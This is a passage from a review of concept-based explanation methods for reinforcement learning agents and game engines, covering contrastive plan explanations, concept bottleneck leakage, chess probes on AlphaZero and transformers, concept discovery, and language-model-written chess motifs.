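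Sreedharan and Kambhampati use Pat Langley's distinction between a preference account, which shows why one decision is better than another, and a process account, which shows how the system reached its decision. Their method gives preference accounts. They warn that presenting one as the agent's reasoning could mislead users about how the agent reasons.

How well an explanation based on a model accounts for an agent's choices depends on how the agent decides. An agent that searches its model correctly will reject a foil (the alternative plan) that fails in that model, so a true statement about the model also helps explain the agent's choices. AlphaZero's tree search is fairly close to this, though it isn't exhaustive and depends on the network. A policy network that maps images straight to actions may not use a model. If a simulator is added so that the method can be applied, the explanation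 describes the simulator rather than the network's decision process.

Sreedharan and Kambhampati propose two checks. The first is to change the concept in the current state and see whether the agent acts differently. If the agent still jumps when there is no skull, the skull probably wasn't why it jumped. The second is to train the concept classifiers on the agent's own activations instead of on the game state. This would show at most that the agent encodes the concept, not that it uses it.

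#### Describing the policy instead

An earlier method, from *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017), does describe the policy. Its algorithms let a robot summarise its behaviour and answer questions about it, including when the controller was trained by deep reinforcement learning. They use concepts to write short logical formulas for the states in which the robot does or doesn't take an action. In DoorKey, such a description might be "I go to the far corner when the door is closed and the key is on the floor".

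If the agent were retrained and behaved differently, this description would change, but the preconditions for walking through a door would stay the same. However, the formula describes when the agent goes to the corner, not what would go wrong if it didn't. Because the formula describes only the agent's behaviour, in ordinary games of Pong it could refer to either the ball or the opponent's paddle and fit that behaviour almost equally well.

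*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) takes a similar approach to "why not" questions about teams. In one example, a user asks why agents 2 and 4 don't complete task C when only task A is done. The method compares this situation with those in which the two agents did complete C, and finds the smallest set of conditions that was missing. One possible answer is that task B may need to be completed first. Because this answer is inferred from what the agents did, B may not be a real precondition for C, and the team may just have a habit of doing B first. Trying C without B in a simulator, as Sreedharan and colleagues would, could show which is the case.

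### Why settle for an answer about the task?

Sreedharan and Kambhampati think that explaining why one plan is preferred over another is especially useful when people and agents plan together. A user who suggests a different route mainly needs to know whether it would work and what it would cost, and may not care how the agent found its own route.

Unlike a bottleneck policy, the agent can also keep whatever internal representation works best, because the user's concepts are used only for explanation. A missing concept can therefore leave some questions unanswered, in which case the list is empty, but it doesn't make the agent play worse.

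The answers are deliberately given as preconditions, effects and costs, which come from the symbolic languages that planning researchers use to describe tasks. Sreedharan and Kambhampati argue that these languages resemble how people ordinarily think about actions. Someone who learns that a push needs the switch to be on can apply this rule to other plans without asking again.

Kambhampati and colleagues want people to use the same symbols both to give an agent rules or preferences and to receive explanations from it. They argue that exchanging only videos or highlighted images puts too much of a burden on people, who invent terms even for skills that are hard to explain in words, such as basketball moves. In EXPAND, one of the systems they describe, a person judges the agent's actions and labels the objects that matter. An object detector then finds these objects in the image, and the agent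 uses the marked regions in training, although it still learns from pixels.

A user may also notice that the stated precondition is wrong, which would reveal a mistake in the agent's model. But correcting a neural network from a sentence is hard, and Sreedharan and Kambhampati describe how to do it as an open question.

These are good reasons to want explanations of the task, but such explanations don't replace evidence about the policy. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent in a new situation needs to know what the agent responds to, and they can't learn that from a correct account of the old situation.

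### Recent extensions

Planning researchers use the term "model reconciliation" for explanations that correct the user's model of the task. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues present the concept method as a way to do this without a shared vocabulary. The original paper describes the method as the special case of model reconciliation where the user's model starts empty.

Explanations that assume the user knows nothing can miss the actual misunderstanding. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) instead uses a language model to predict where the user's model of the world differs from the robot's, based on the user's question and the robot's data. If someone asks why the robot went to the kitchen, for example, the answer may be that the cup is no longer on the table, which no rule about actions would tell them. If the prediction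 is wrong, the user may receive a correct fact that doesn't answer their question.

Users may also not want to write out a complete foil. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a system that lets them ask why a plan includes a certain action. The system removes that action from the planner's model and plans again. If another plan exists, users can compare it with the original. This works for planners that already have a symbolic model. An agent with a simulator could similarly search for a plan that avoids the action, and Sreedharan and colleagues' method could then explain what is wrong with that plan.

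These methods all focus on the foil, but answering "why this and not that?" also involves explaining the chosen plan. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest doing this by demonstrating the plan and listing the concepts that hold at each step. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) uses the foil to select the reasons for the agent's action that also distinguish it from the alternative. BDI ("belief, desire, intention") agents choose actions using explicit goals and beliefs, so their explanations can cite conditions that the program actually checked, which deep reinforcement learning agents lack.

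Baier and colleagues note that few researchers have extended model reconciliation to reinforcement learning. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) proposes a version for reinforcement learning agents that adds explanation nodes to a Bayesian network, but leaves experiments to future work.

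## Does the agent's concept mean what the user's word means?

The agent's concept may differ from what the user means by the word, even if the detector for the concept scores well. A high score shows that the detector, which may be a probe, classifier or concept predictor, matched the labels on the test states. Its output may still differ from the user's judgment on other states, and may carry information unrelated to the word. Researchers have demonstrated these problems mostly in image classifiers, and tests on agents are rare.

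### Three errors behind a good score

A detector for "the door is open" in DoorKey could be responding only to the key being gone from the grid, because the agent usually opens the door soon after picking up the key. Suppose that in 1,000 ordinary states, the key is on the floor and the door is closed in 550, the agent is carrying the key to a closed door in 50, and the door is open in 400. The detector is right in 95% of these states, but it is wrong in all 50 where the agent has the key and still has to unlock the door, which is when a user is most likely to ask about the door.

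A better detector might respond to the picture of an open door, while the user may take "open" to mean that the agent can get through. The two rules give the same answer in every ordinary game. But if someone puts a ball in the doorway, the detector still detects an open door, and the user would say that the way is blocked. More data from ordinary games wouldn't reveal this difference, because none of them has a ball there. In a real example of two rules differing on unusual states, a probe on AlphaZero disagreed with Stockfish's formula in the positions with a queen to take.

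The detector's value can also carry extra information, which is called leakage. Imagine a version of DoorKey where the goal is in either the top or the bottom corner beyond the door, and the policy has no concept for the goal's position. Joint training could hide that position in the value d for "door open". Suppose the agent, once through the door, goes up if 100d − 95 is positive and down if it is negative:

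| Goal | Predicted d | 100d − 95 | After correcting d to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top corner | 0.98 | 3 (up) | 5 (up) |
| Bottom corner | 0.92 | −3 (down) | 5 (up, wrong) |

Both values round to "open", so the concept accuracy is perfect. A user who sees 0.92 will probably read it as slight doubt about whether the door is open. If she corrects it to 1, the true value, the agent goes to the wrong corner.

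To tell whether an agent has learned a concept or a property correlated with it, researchers have to separate the two. Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent in Pong, and also built a version where the opponent stays on the screen but stops moving after it returns the ball. The second test is cleaner because it breaks the correlation without removing anything from the picture.

### Chess with shuffled pieces

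In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) used Chess960 to test a transformer with 270 million parameters on unusual positions. Chess960 has almost the same rules as chess, but the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, so memorised openings don't help. Strategic ideas such as knight outposts (protected squares deep in enemy territory) still apply. The transformer plays standard chess at about 2750 Elo without any search, but is closer to amateur level at Chess960. Its developers trained it on Stockfish's evaluations rather than by reinforcement learning, so the results apply to agents like AlphaZero only by analogy.

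The standard positions came from a collection of 1,500 that experts had sorted by strategic theme, of which the researchers kept six themes. For Chess960, players rated above 2200 labelled 240 positions, 40 for each theme. The researchers then trained three kinds of probe on the network's activations. The most accurate was a concept vector, fitted so that positions with the concept score higher than positions without it. These are its accuracies:

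| Concept | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on both | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 86.9% | 76.5% |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawn | 84.6% | 75.8% | 83.9% | 68.7% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 82.2% | 72.5% |
| Advancing the a, b or c pawn | 83.3% | 76.5% | 82.7% | 74.2% |
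| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 78.3% | 65.6% |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% | 82.8% | 74.6% |

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding the concepts, and report that its probes lose 10–20% accuracy on Chess960. But in their results, accuracy falls by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three kinds of probe, and only 4 of the 18 drops reach 10 points. Some of the drops may be due to chance. If each Chess960 test used 40 positions with the concept and 40 without, an accuracy of 73% would have a standard error of about 5 points, which is more than the drop for centre control.

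The larger drops are probably real, but the probe could be at fault instead of the network. A probe trained on standard chess can rely on anything that tends to accompany an outpost there, such as a common arrangement of pawns. If Chess960 positions lack that arrangement, the probe will fail even if the network encodes outposts.

Training the probe on Chess960 should fix this, but it didn't help with outposts. With 40 examples of each concept, though, five-fold cross-validation leaves only 32 to fit a vector with 1,024 weights. The probes seem to have been short of data in general, since adding the Chess960 positions raised the accuracy for centre control above its level on standard chess. A more informative test would train a probe on both kinds of position and report its accuracy on Chess960 alone. Running the same probes on the raw board would also help, because if they lost as much accuracy,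 the drop would not be due to how the network represents chess.

### Are the deeper layers "alien"?

Lomasov and colleagues also compared layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer network. Accuracy was mostly 70–85% in the early layers and 50–65% by layer 15. They conclude that the early layers represent chess as people do, while the deeper ones, which produce the strong play, become increasingly "alien".

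The early-layer results don't show that the network has human concepts. By layer 2, the network has barely processed the board, and without a raw-board control, the 85% could mean only that the concept is easy to read from the position itself.

The evidence about the late layers is also weak. The network reads a position and a candidate move as a sequence of 79 tokens, and two of the three probes looked only at the last one. Late in the network, that token is used to evaluate the move, so information about outposts may be stored in other tokens. The third probe reads all the tokens but applies the same token weights to all 1,024 dimensions. Even on standard chess it was only 57% to 67% accurate, so its failure in late layers means little.

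Some concepts also become harder to decode from AlphaZero's late layers. The network may have discarded the information or stored it in another form, but in neither case has it replaced the human concept with a different one.

To show that a late layer uses an alien concept, researchers would have to find that concept, show that it sorts positions differently from the human one, and test whether changing it changes the network's moves. They could also change the activations that represent the human concept in an early layer. If the network's moves then changed as a chess player would expect, the network would be using the human concept, even if nobody could read that concept from layer 15.

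### How information leaks into a named concept

A concept predictor usually outputs a probability, and the exact probability depends on more than the concept. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained a network to say whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using pictures that included neither. The right answer was always no, so the true concepts carried no information. They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two outputs. The second network was right 69% of the time, instead of the expected 50%.

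This happens because the output depends on how far a picture is from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and that distance partly indicates what kind of picture it is. The output for "4" correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the pictures differed, and that direction alone separated odd from even with 86% accuracy.

So training the concept predictor separately, as LICORICE does, doesn't rule out leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues also tested two other remedies:

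- They gave the network an extra unnamed output to hold whatever the concepts left out. The task was to say whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, with named concepts for only two of them. The true values of those two concepts give an AUC of 0.875, but a jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999 by hiding the third number in the other two values. The extra output didn't reliably take over the missing concept.
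- They used a method that makes concept values uncorrelated. Each value could still be used to predict the other concepts, because uncorrelated values can be related in more complicated ways.

Rounding every value to 0 or 1 removes much of the leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found that rounding brought accuracy back to about 50% on data where the concepts were irrelevant to the answer. But rounding throws away the predictor's uncertainty, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can reveal a lot about a picture.

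#### Measuring it

If a policy does better than the best possible policy that sees only the true concept values, it must be using other information. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures this leakage in classifiers as the accuracy above the best achievable from the true concept values alone. The measure misses leakage in models that don't exceed that limit.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure the information directly. Their first score is based on how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the true concept does:

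I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)

Here ĉ is the predicted concept, c is its true value and y is the right answer. In one of their examples, there are two yes-or-no concepts, and the answer is yes if either is true. If the concepts are independent and each is true half the time, the true value of the first concept carries 0.31 of the 0.81 bits needed to know the answer. If its predicted value fully determines the answer, the other 0.5 bits have leaked. In their experiment, when training put little weight on concept accuracy, the predicted values of the first concept were distributed more like the answer than like the concept. Their second score similarly measures the extra information that one predicted concept carries about another concept.

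These scores predicted well how different models would respond to corrections. However, a model can also have a low leakage score because it ignores its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs. The one with almost no leakage (0.002, versus 0.052 for a standard bottleneck) predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) and *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) both penalise this extra information during training. In the second paper, the penalised models' accuracy rose steadily as the researchers corrected more groups of concepts, while the accuracy of ordinary jointly trained models fell partway through.

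### Is leakage always harmful?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real vocabularies are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 concepts, a bird classifier without leakage identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A model that also had 500 unnamed numbers identified 73.3%, and it predicted the named concepts almost as accurately as the first model. Correcting its concept values also improved its results, because training penalized mistakes it made when given the true values of all the concepts.

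He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The unnamed part must hold everything relevant that the concepts leave out, and each concept's own information must be in the part that a correction changes. But Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that corrections can do unlimited harm even if the second condition holds exactly and the first almost exactly. This is because a correction changes the concept but not the unnamed part, and the model may combine the two badly. They also found that training on fully corrected concepts doesn't reliably make it safe to correct only some of them, as a user normally would. Adding a penalty whenever one more correction made the result worse greatly reduced this harm.

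The effect of the extra information on a reader depends on where it is stored. If it is in separate unnamed numbers, the explanation is incomplete, but "door open" can still mean that the door is open. If it is hidden in the value for "door open", the label itself is misleading. Espinosa Zarlenga's best example is of the first kind, so it defends incomplete explanations well but misleading labels less well.

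### Leakage in reinforcement learning

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* reports one direct test in Clean Up, a game where a team has to deal with pollution and collect apples. At every step of play, a program replaced every predicted concept with its true value, and the reward fell very slightly. The thesis concludes that there was some leakage but that the agents mostly encode the real concepts.

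This is reasonable, but the test may understate the leakage. Correcting real errors should raise the reward and destroying leaked information should lower it, so a small net change could be the result of two larger changes that partly cancel out.

The game of tag gives some indirect evidence. Correcting every concept raised the hard policy's win rate in all three simulated versions, so the policy can't have depended much on leaked information. The policy also did far worse without the concepts for orientation and position, so joint training evidently didn't hide most of that information in the remaining concepts, though it could have. However, neither study measured what else the concept values contained, and each covered only one game, which is very little evidence.

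A policy can also avoid a mismatch between its concepts and the user's words by computing the concepts with fixed formulas, as Delfosse and colleagues do for relations between objects. This only works for concepts that someone can define with a formula.

### A definition of a match

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define when a machine's concepts match a person's. They imagine a user who has a knob for each of her own concepts and a display of the machine's values. She turns one knob at a time and watches the display. If she can work out which value goes with which knob, she can safely give the value and the concept the same name.

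In the simplest case, where each knob turns independently, a machine value m matches the user's concept g if

m = μ(g, noise)

and two conditions hold. First, m depends on g alone, so it doesn't change when the user holds g fixed and turns the other knobs. Second, μ always moves in one direction, so that as g increases, m on average either always rises or always falls.

The second condition is there because a value can depend on a single concept and still be useless to a person. Suppose a detector outputs 0.3, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6 when the key is one, two, three and four cells away. The output depends only on the distance and identifies it perfectly, but a user who sees the output rise can't tell whether the key is nearer or further away.

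A researcher can measure failures of the first condition by holding the user's concept fixed, varying everything else, and recording the largest shift in the machine's value. The score is the average of this largest shift over the concept's settings, and zero is perfect. The detector that responds to the missing key clearly fails, because its output jumps from 0 to 1 if someone takes away the key while the door stays closed. The detector that responds to the picture of the door also fails this test, but only if the researcher thinks to put a ball in the doorway.

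Marconato and colleagues prove that concepts matching in this sense can't leak. They also explain why leakage can appear only in unfamiliar situations. In one experiment they discuss, a network learned the shape and size of objects that were always in the centre of the picture. When the objects moved to the edges, the values for shape and size also contained information about their position.

Many concepts don't correspond to a single, independent value in the machine. A user may think of an object's position as one concept while the machine stores it as an angle and a distance, so the definition of a match also allows groups of related concepts to match as a whole. The user must then be able to predict how the machine's values will change, which depends on the person and can only be checked in a user study. Concepts may also affect each other. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour,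 for example, so changing the temperature should change the machine's values for both temperature and colour.

In a simple video game, researchers can change one concept alone by editing the state, but in chess they rarely can. Even a perfect match would not show that the agent uses the concept, since the definition covers only how the user's concepts affect the machine's values, not what the agent does with those values.

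### Whose "king safety"?

The definition assumes that the user's concept is known, but people use the same word differently. Marconato and colleagues point out that labels from a public dataset may not match what a particular user means, and that doctors and patients need different concepts. In chess, one expert may judge king safety mainly by the pawns in front of the king, and another by how many enemy pieces are nearby. Lomasov and colleagues don't report how often their experts agreed, so some of the probes' errors could be disagreements between people.

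Whose meaning the agent should match depends on who will read the explanation. A coach who uses the agent to analyse her own games needs it to use the word as she does. A beginner is probably better off with his teacher's meaning, since he is trying to learn what the word means. For an explanation that strangers will read, a published formula such as Stockfish 8's is a sensible choice even if no expert fully agrees with it, because anyone can look it up.

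Averaging the experts' labels is tempting but can produce a concept that nobody holds. Suppose two experts look at 200 pairs of positions and say in which one White's king is safer. (Comparisons are enough here, because the second condition is only about order.) The experts agree on 160 pairs, and the detector agrees with both of them on 152 of these. Its overall agreement depends on the 40 disputed pairs:

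| Detector's choices on the 40 disputed pairs | Agreement with expert A | Agreement with expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with A on 34 | 93% | 79% |
| Sides with each on 20 | 86% | 86% |

The experts agree with each other on only 80% of pairs. In the first row, the detector has clearly learned A's concept, so B should read "king safety" as A's judgment, which sometimes differs from B's. In the second row, the detector doesn't consistently follow either expert's meaning on the pairs where they disagree, although it looks excellent because it agrees with each expert more often than they agree with each other.

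A good test would include many disputed positions and pairs of positions that differ by a single change, such as one pawn moved away from the king. Within each pair, the detector's value and the expert's judgement should change in the same direction. The researchers could also hide the concept's name, show the expert how the value changes from position to position, and ask her which word fits or what the value will be in the next position. Researchers don't seem to have published such a test for a game-playing agent.

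The detector's output might also differ consistently from every expert's judgment and predict results better than any of them. Stockfish's neural network may be an example, since it seems to evaluate attacks on the king more realistically than the handcrafted formula. Retraining the detector to match the experts would hide what the network does, and calling its output "king safety" would mislead people who use that term. Treating it as a new concept with its own name would be more accurate.

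## What can be done when the user's vocabulary has no word for it?

If the user has a concept that the system lacks, she can teach it to the system with a few hundred labelled examples. If nobody has a word for what an agent has learned, researchers can search the agent's network for the concept and teach it through examples, or have a language model write definitions and keep the ones that fit the data. Both methods have produced candidate concepts, but it is doubtful how many of them people can use.

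Kambhampati and colleagues expect most starting vocabularies to be incomplete. When a system detects a gap, for example because a search for a missing precondition returns an empty list, they suggest highlighting the relevant part of the image to help the user think of the right word. They also warn that a system may fail to detect the gap. If a user steers a robot around a wet patch in the kitchen, a system with no concept for "wet" might infer that she wants the robot to avoid the kitchen.

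### Teaching the system a new word

*Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) describes PRESCA, a system that learns new concepts from its users. Here the user wants to give an instruction rather than receive an explanation. An agent in a 7×7 grid modelled on Minecraft has to bring a ladder to a target. It can make one from a plank, or fetch a broken ladder from a storage area and repair it. The user wants the agent to stay out of the storage area, but the system has no concept for that.

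The obvious method is to show her random states and ask whether the agent is in the storage area. If this were true in 2% of states, finding 100 positive examples would take about 5,000 questions. PRESCA needs far fewer because it starts from a concept it can already detect. Suppose it can tell when the agent has a broken ladder, and the user says that the agent must be in the storage area to pick one up. PRESCA then proceeds as follows:

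1. The agent acts at random until "has a broken ladder" changes from false to true. It must have been in the storage area just before, so that state is a positive example that needs no question. PRESCA collects 40 of these.
2. The agent takes short random walks from these states, because neighbouring states are probably in the storage area too. The user labels the states along the way until there are 100 positive examples.
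3. The user labels random states, most of which are negative, until there are 200 negative examples.
4. PRESCA trains a classifier on the labelled images. It then retrains the agent with a penalty for every state in which the classifier detects the storage area.

This took 303 questions.

The known concept may be several steps away from the new one. For example, if PRESCA can only detect that the agent has a ladder, it first has to learn "has a broken ladder". Such intermediate concepts don't need very accurate classifiers, so the user just draws a box around the relevant part of 15 images, and software labels other images by whether they contain a similar patch. If the resulting classifier is unreliable, PRESCA goes back to asking questions.

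| Concept the system already knows | Steps to "in the storage area" | Questions | Boxes drawn | Questions without using boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a broken ladder | 1 | 303 | 0 | (not needed) |
| Has a ladder | 2 | 381 | 15 | 527 |
| Ladder is at the target | 3 | 382 | 30 | 689 |

The retrained agent delivered the ladder on all ten maps without entering the storage area. The original agent always entered it because the researchers had given it an extra reward for picking up the broken ladder.

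These figures are encouraging, but the test was easy. The "user" was a program that never made a mistake, and the agent was tested on the same ten maps that supplied the examples. Soni and colleagues also didn't compare PRESCA with asking about random states, so the size of the saving is unknown.

The method also assumes that the concept is rare, that it usually stays true for several steps, and that the user knows of something that requires it. These assumptions suit concepts about places and possessions better than judgements. King safety in chess meets none of them very well, because a king is safe in many positions, a single move can expose it, and no later event strictly requires the king to be safe.

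PRESCA keeps each new concept for future users, which spreads the effort of learning it across more people. This only helps if those users mean the same thing by the word.

### What AlphaZero knows and people don't

With PRESCA, the user already has the concept and the system has to learn it. Schut and colleagues study the opposite case. They write M for machine knowledge and H for human knowledge. Probes for human concepts can only find things in the overlap, M ∩ H. The set difference, M − H, is the machine knowledge that humans lack.

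Their example of something in M − H is the 37th move of AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators. H differs from person to person, and most of a grandmaster's knowledge would be new to a beginner, so Schut and colleagues compare AlphaZero with top players.

"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" defines a concept as a "unit of knowledge" that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. In practice, a concept is a direction in AlphaZero's activations, and it doesn't need an existing name such as "king safety".

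#### Finding a direction

AlphaZero's tree search produces one line of play that it prefers and many that it rejects. Schut and colleagues look for a concept vector that scores the chosen line above the rejected ones. Let z⁺ₜ be a layer's activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ the activations after t moves of a rejected line that branches off at move j. They look for the vector v that minimises

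Σᵢ |vᵢ|, such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every t and j

Minimising this sum makes most entries of v zero, as the L1 penalty does for probes. A vector of all zeros would satisfy every condition as literally stated, so a working version has to require some gap between the scores. Suppose a layer's three activations are (3, 1, 0) in the chosen line and (1, 1, 1) in a rejected one, and the required gap is 1. The best vector is then (0.5, 0, 0), which scores the two lines 1.5 and 0.5.

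For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the researchers reverse the inequality. They also leave out rejected lines that the search rated about as good as the chosen one. To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late, they search only positions where two strong versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, choose different moves.

The researchers first checked the method on labelled examples of familiar concepts. At the last layer before the policy and value heads, its vectors ranked new examples correctly 99% of the time for concepts describing which pieces are on the board, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's concepts, compared with about 50% for guessing. For the piece concepts, ten examples were often enough.

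Errors are much more likely without labels. With 16,384 activations to combine, a great many vectors can satisfy the conditions from one position, and most of them probably reflect something peculiar to that position. The method therefore depends heavily on its filters.

#### Can another network learn it?

The researchers first test whether a candidate can be taught. They collect its prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one. The student is the latest AlphaZero checkpoint that agrees with the final network's preferred move in less than 20% of these positions. They train the student to imitate the final network on some of the prototypes and test it on the rest.

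This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. In the examples Schut and colleagues show, students trained on prototypes improved faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, reports that 50 passes through a small set of prototypes were equivalent to between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

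However, the students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions, so part of what they learned was general chess skill. Positions that share no single idea can still be good training material, so a student can improve on them without learning a concept. Testing each student on another concept's prototypes would help to separate learning the concept from general improvement.

#### Is it new to people?

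The remaining candidates then go through a novelty filter. The researchers run 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through AlphaZero's network. For each set, they compute the main directions in which the activations vary. They then measure how well k directions from each set can reconstruct the concept vector:

novelty = (error using k directions from human games) − (error using k directions from AlphaZero's games)

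The error is the squared length of the part of the vector that the k directions can't reproduce. Suppose the vector is (0.6, 0.8) and k is 1. If the main direction in human games is (1, 0), it can reproduce the 0.6 but not the 0.8, so the error is 0.64. If the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1), the error is 0.36, and the novelty score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. A candidate passes only if its score is positive for every k tested.

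This removed a further 27.1%. Out of 1,000 original candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

To support the claim that M − H is not empty, Schut and colleagues also count the independent directions in each set of activations, which they treat as a rough count of concepts. At the last layer before the heads, they find 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. More varied positions could also produce a higher count, but Schut and colleagues reject this explanation because the raw boards have almost the same number of directions (728 and 730).

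That argument is weak because the count for raw boards barely depends on how pieces are combined. If every type of piece visits every square in both sets of games, the counts will be similar even if one set has much stranger arrangements of pieces. A network that responds to arrangements could then produce more directions for that set without having any concept that people lack.

The novelty score has a similar problem. The candidate vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games may fit them better even when the idea is familiar. To check this, the researchers could use AlphaZero's games to find vectors for well-known themes and score those too. If most of them also counted as novel, the filter would be measuring a vector's source rather than the novelty of its idea.

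An idea can also be missing from human games even though players know it. Schut and colleagues point out that people often choose simple moves to reduce the risk of a mistake, while AlphaZero chooses moves without regard to complexity or how long a win takes. A grandmaster may understand a slow, complicated plan and still avoid it. The filter compares human games with AlphaZero's, and games are only indirect evidence of what people know.

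#### Linking new concepts to named ones

The method produces a vector and some example positions, but no description. Schut and colleagues therefore build a graph that links each new concept to human concepts. The strength of each link depends on how closely the two concepts are related and how often they occur together.

One new concept has strong links to "space" and "recapture". In one example, White moves a bishop to g5, provoking Black to push a pawn to h6, then retreats the bishop to e3. A grandmaster had suggested moving it straight to e3. The detour matters because the pawn move weakens the protection of Black's king, which makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. In another example, White prepares to advance one of the pawns in front of its king to gain space.

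A second concept is linked positively to rook activity and negatively to king safety. In its examples, White is behind in material but plays for space and active pieces, and gives less priority than usual to protecting its king.

These links are too general to define a concept, because many ordinary plans gain space and lead to a recapture. If the links captured everything about the new concept, it would be a combination of old concepts, so anything new must be in what they leave out. Schut and colleagues admit it isn't clear exactly what the examples have in common. They also interpreted the links after seeing the examples, which makes it easy to find a match.

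There is also no direct evidence that AlphaZero uses these concepts to choose its moves. The vectors score chosen lines higher because the researchers selected vectors that do so, and the amplification experiment covered only familiar themes. The researchers separately tested whether four grandmasters could learn the concepts, and the next section describes the results.

### Having a language model write definitions

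A third approach starts with definitions instead of activations. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) introduces BinProp, in which a language model writes "motifs". Each motif has a name, a one-sentence description, and a short Python program that takes a chess position and returns true or false.

BinProp tests every motif on 200,000 positions from strong online games. In half of them, Stockfish 18 puts the player to move ahead by 1.25 to 2.5 pawns, and in the other half it puts that player behind by the same amount. The motif's score is

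Δ = (share of winning positions where it is true) − (share of losing positions where it is true)

For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of winning positions and 5.5% of losing ones, so its Δ is 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps motifs with a Δ above 1 percentage point. If an existing motif already covers more than 70% of the winning positions where a new one is true, the new motif replaces it if its Δ is higher and is rejected otherwise. The language model receives the results, including positions where its motif failed, and makes 100 attempts in total.

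To explain why one move is better than another, BinProp has Stockfish play out several continuations of each. It then selects motifs that are usually true after the better move and usually false after the worse one, and a language model turns them into text.

#### The test with nearby negatives

It is easy to find some difference between two small groups of positions. In one of Press and Golubev's examples, "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the good continuations from the bad ones perfectly but says almost nothing about why White is better. They therefore test motifs on three kinds of new position:

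- Positives follow the better move and keep the advantage.
- Negatives follow the worse move.
- Nearby negatives begin like a positive, with the better move, but the player makes a weaker move later and loses the advantage.

Black still has the pawn on d6 in the nearby negative, so the motif fails there. Each test uses eight positions of each kind, and the motif's generalisation score is the lowest of its accuracies on the three kinds. A motif that is right for 7 of the positives, 8 of the negatives and 2 of the nearby negatives scores 2/8, or 25%.

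Press and Golubev ran this test on 100 starting positions from master games, using eight language models. With direct prompting, a model received four positive and four negative examples and wrote motifs for them. With BinProp, it used the motifs it had already discovered.

| Language model | Direct prompting | BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% |
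| GLM-5.2 | 5.1% | 23.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 10.2% | 17.4% |

Every model improved, although DeepSeek's gain is small enough to be due to chance. With direct prompting, the models often wrote motifs about particular squares, such as a white queen on d1 and a black queen on a5.

The scores are still low. Because only the lowest of three accuracies counts, tossing a coin for each position would average about 35%, more than any of these models achieved. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a real motif tends to give the same answer for similar boards and can be wrong about a whole group at once. But it shows that even the best motifs usually fail badly on at least one kind of position.

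The generalisation score seems to measure something useful. Press and Golubev built simple evaluators from random sets of ten motifs, and those built from sets with higher scores more often matched Stockfish's choice of the better continuation (a correlation of 0.66).

The improvement seems to come mainly from having a stock of general motifs and checking which ones fit the position. When the researchers skipped this check for four of the models, Qwen's score fell to 1.6% and GLM's to 1.2%. Choosing at random among the motifs that fit worked about as well as BinProp's ranking. The feedback loop may matter less. In shorter runs, three of the four best models did better when they wrote each motif without seeing earlier attempts or results, but there was only one run per model.

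BinProp also raised the scores of all eight models in Go and shogi. In draughts it raised the scores of seven, but Fable 5's score fell from 35.5% to 24.1%.

#### An explanation of positions, not of the engine

BinProp doesn't use an engine's internals, so it would give the same explanations for any engine with the same evaluations. Explanations from concept classifiers have this limit too. Press and Golubev state that their score doesn't measure whether a motif reproduces the engine's reasoning.

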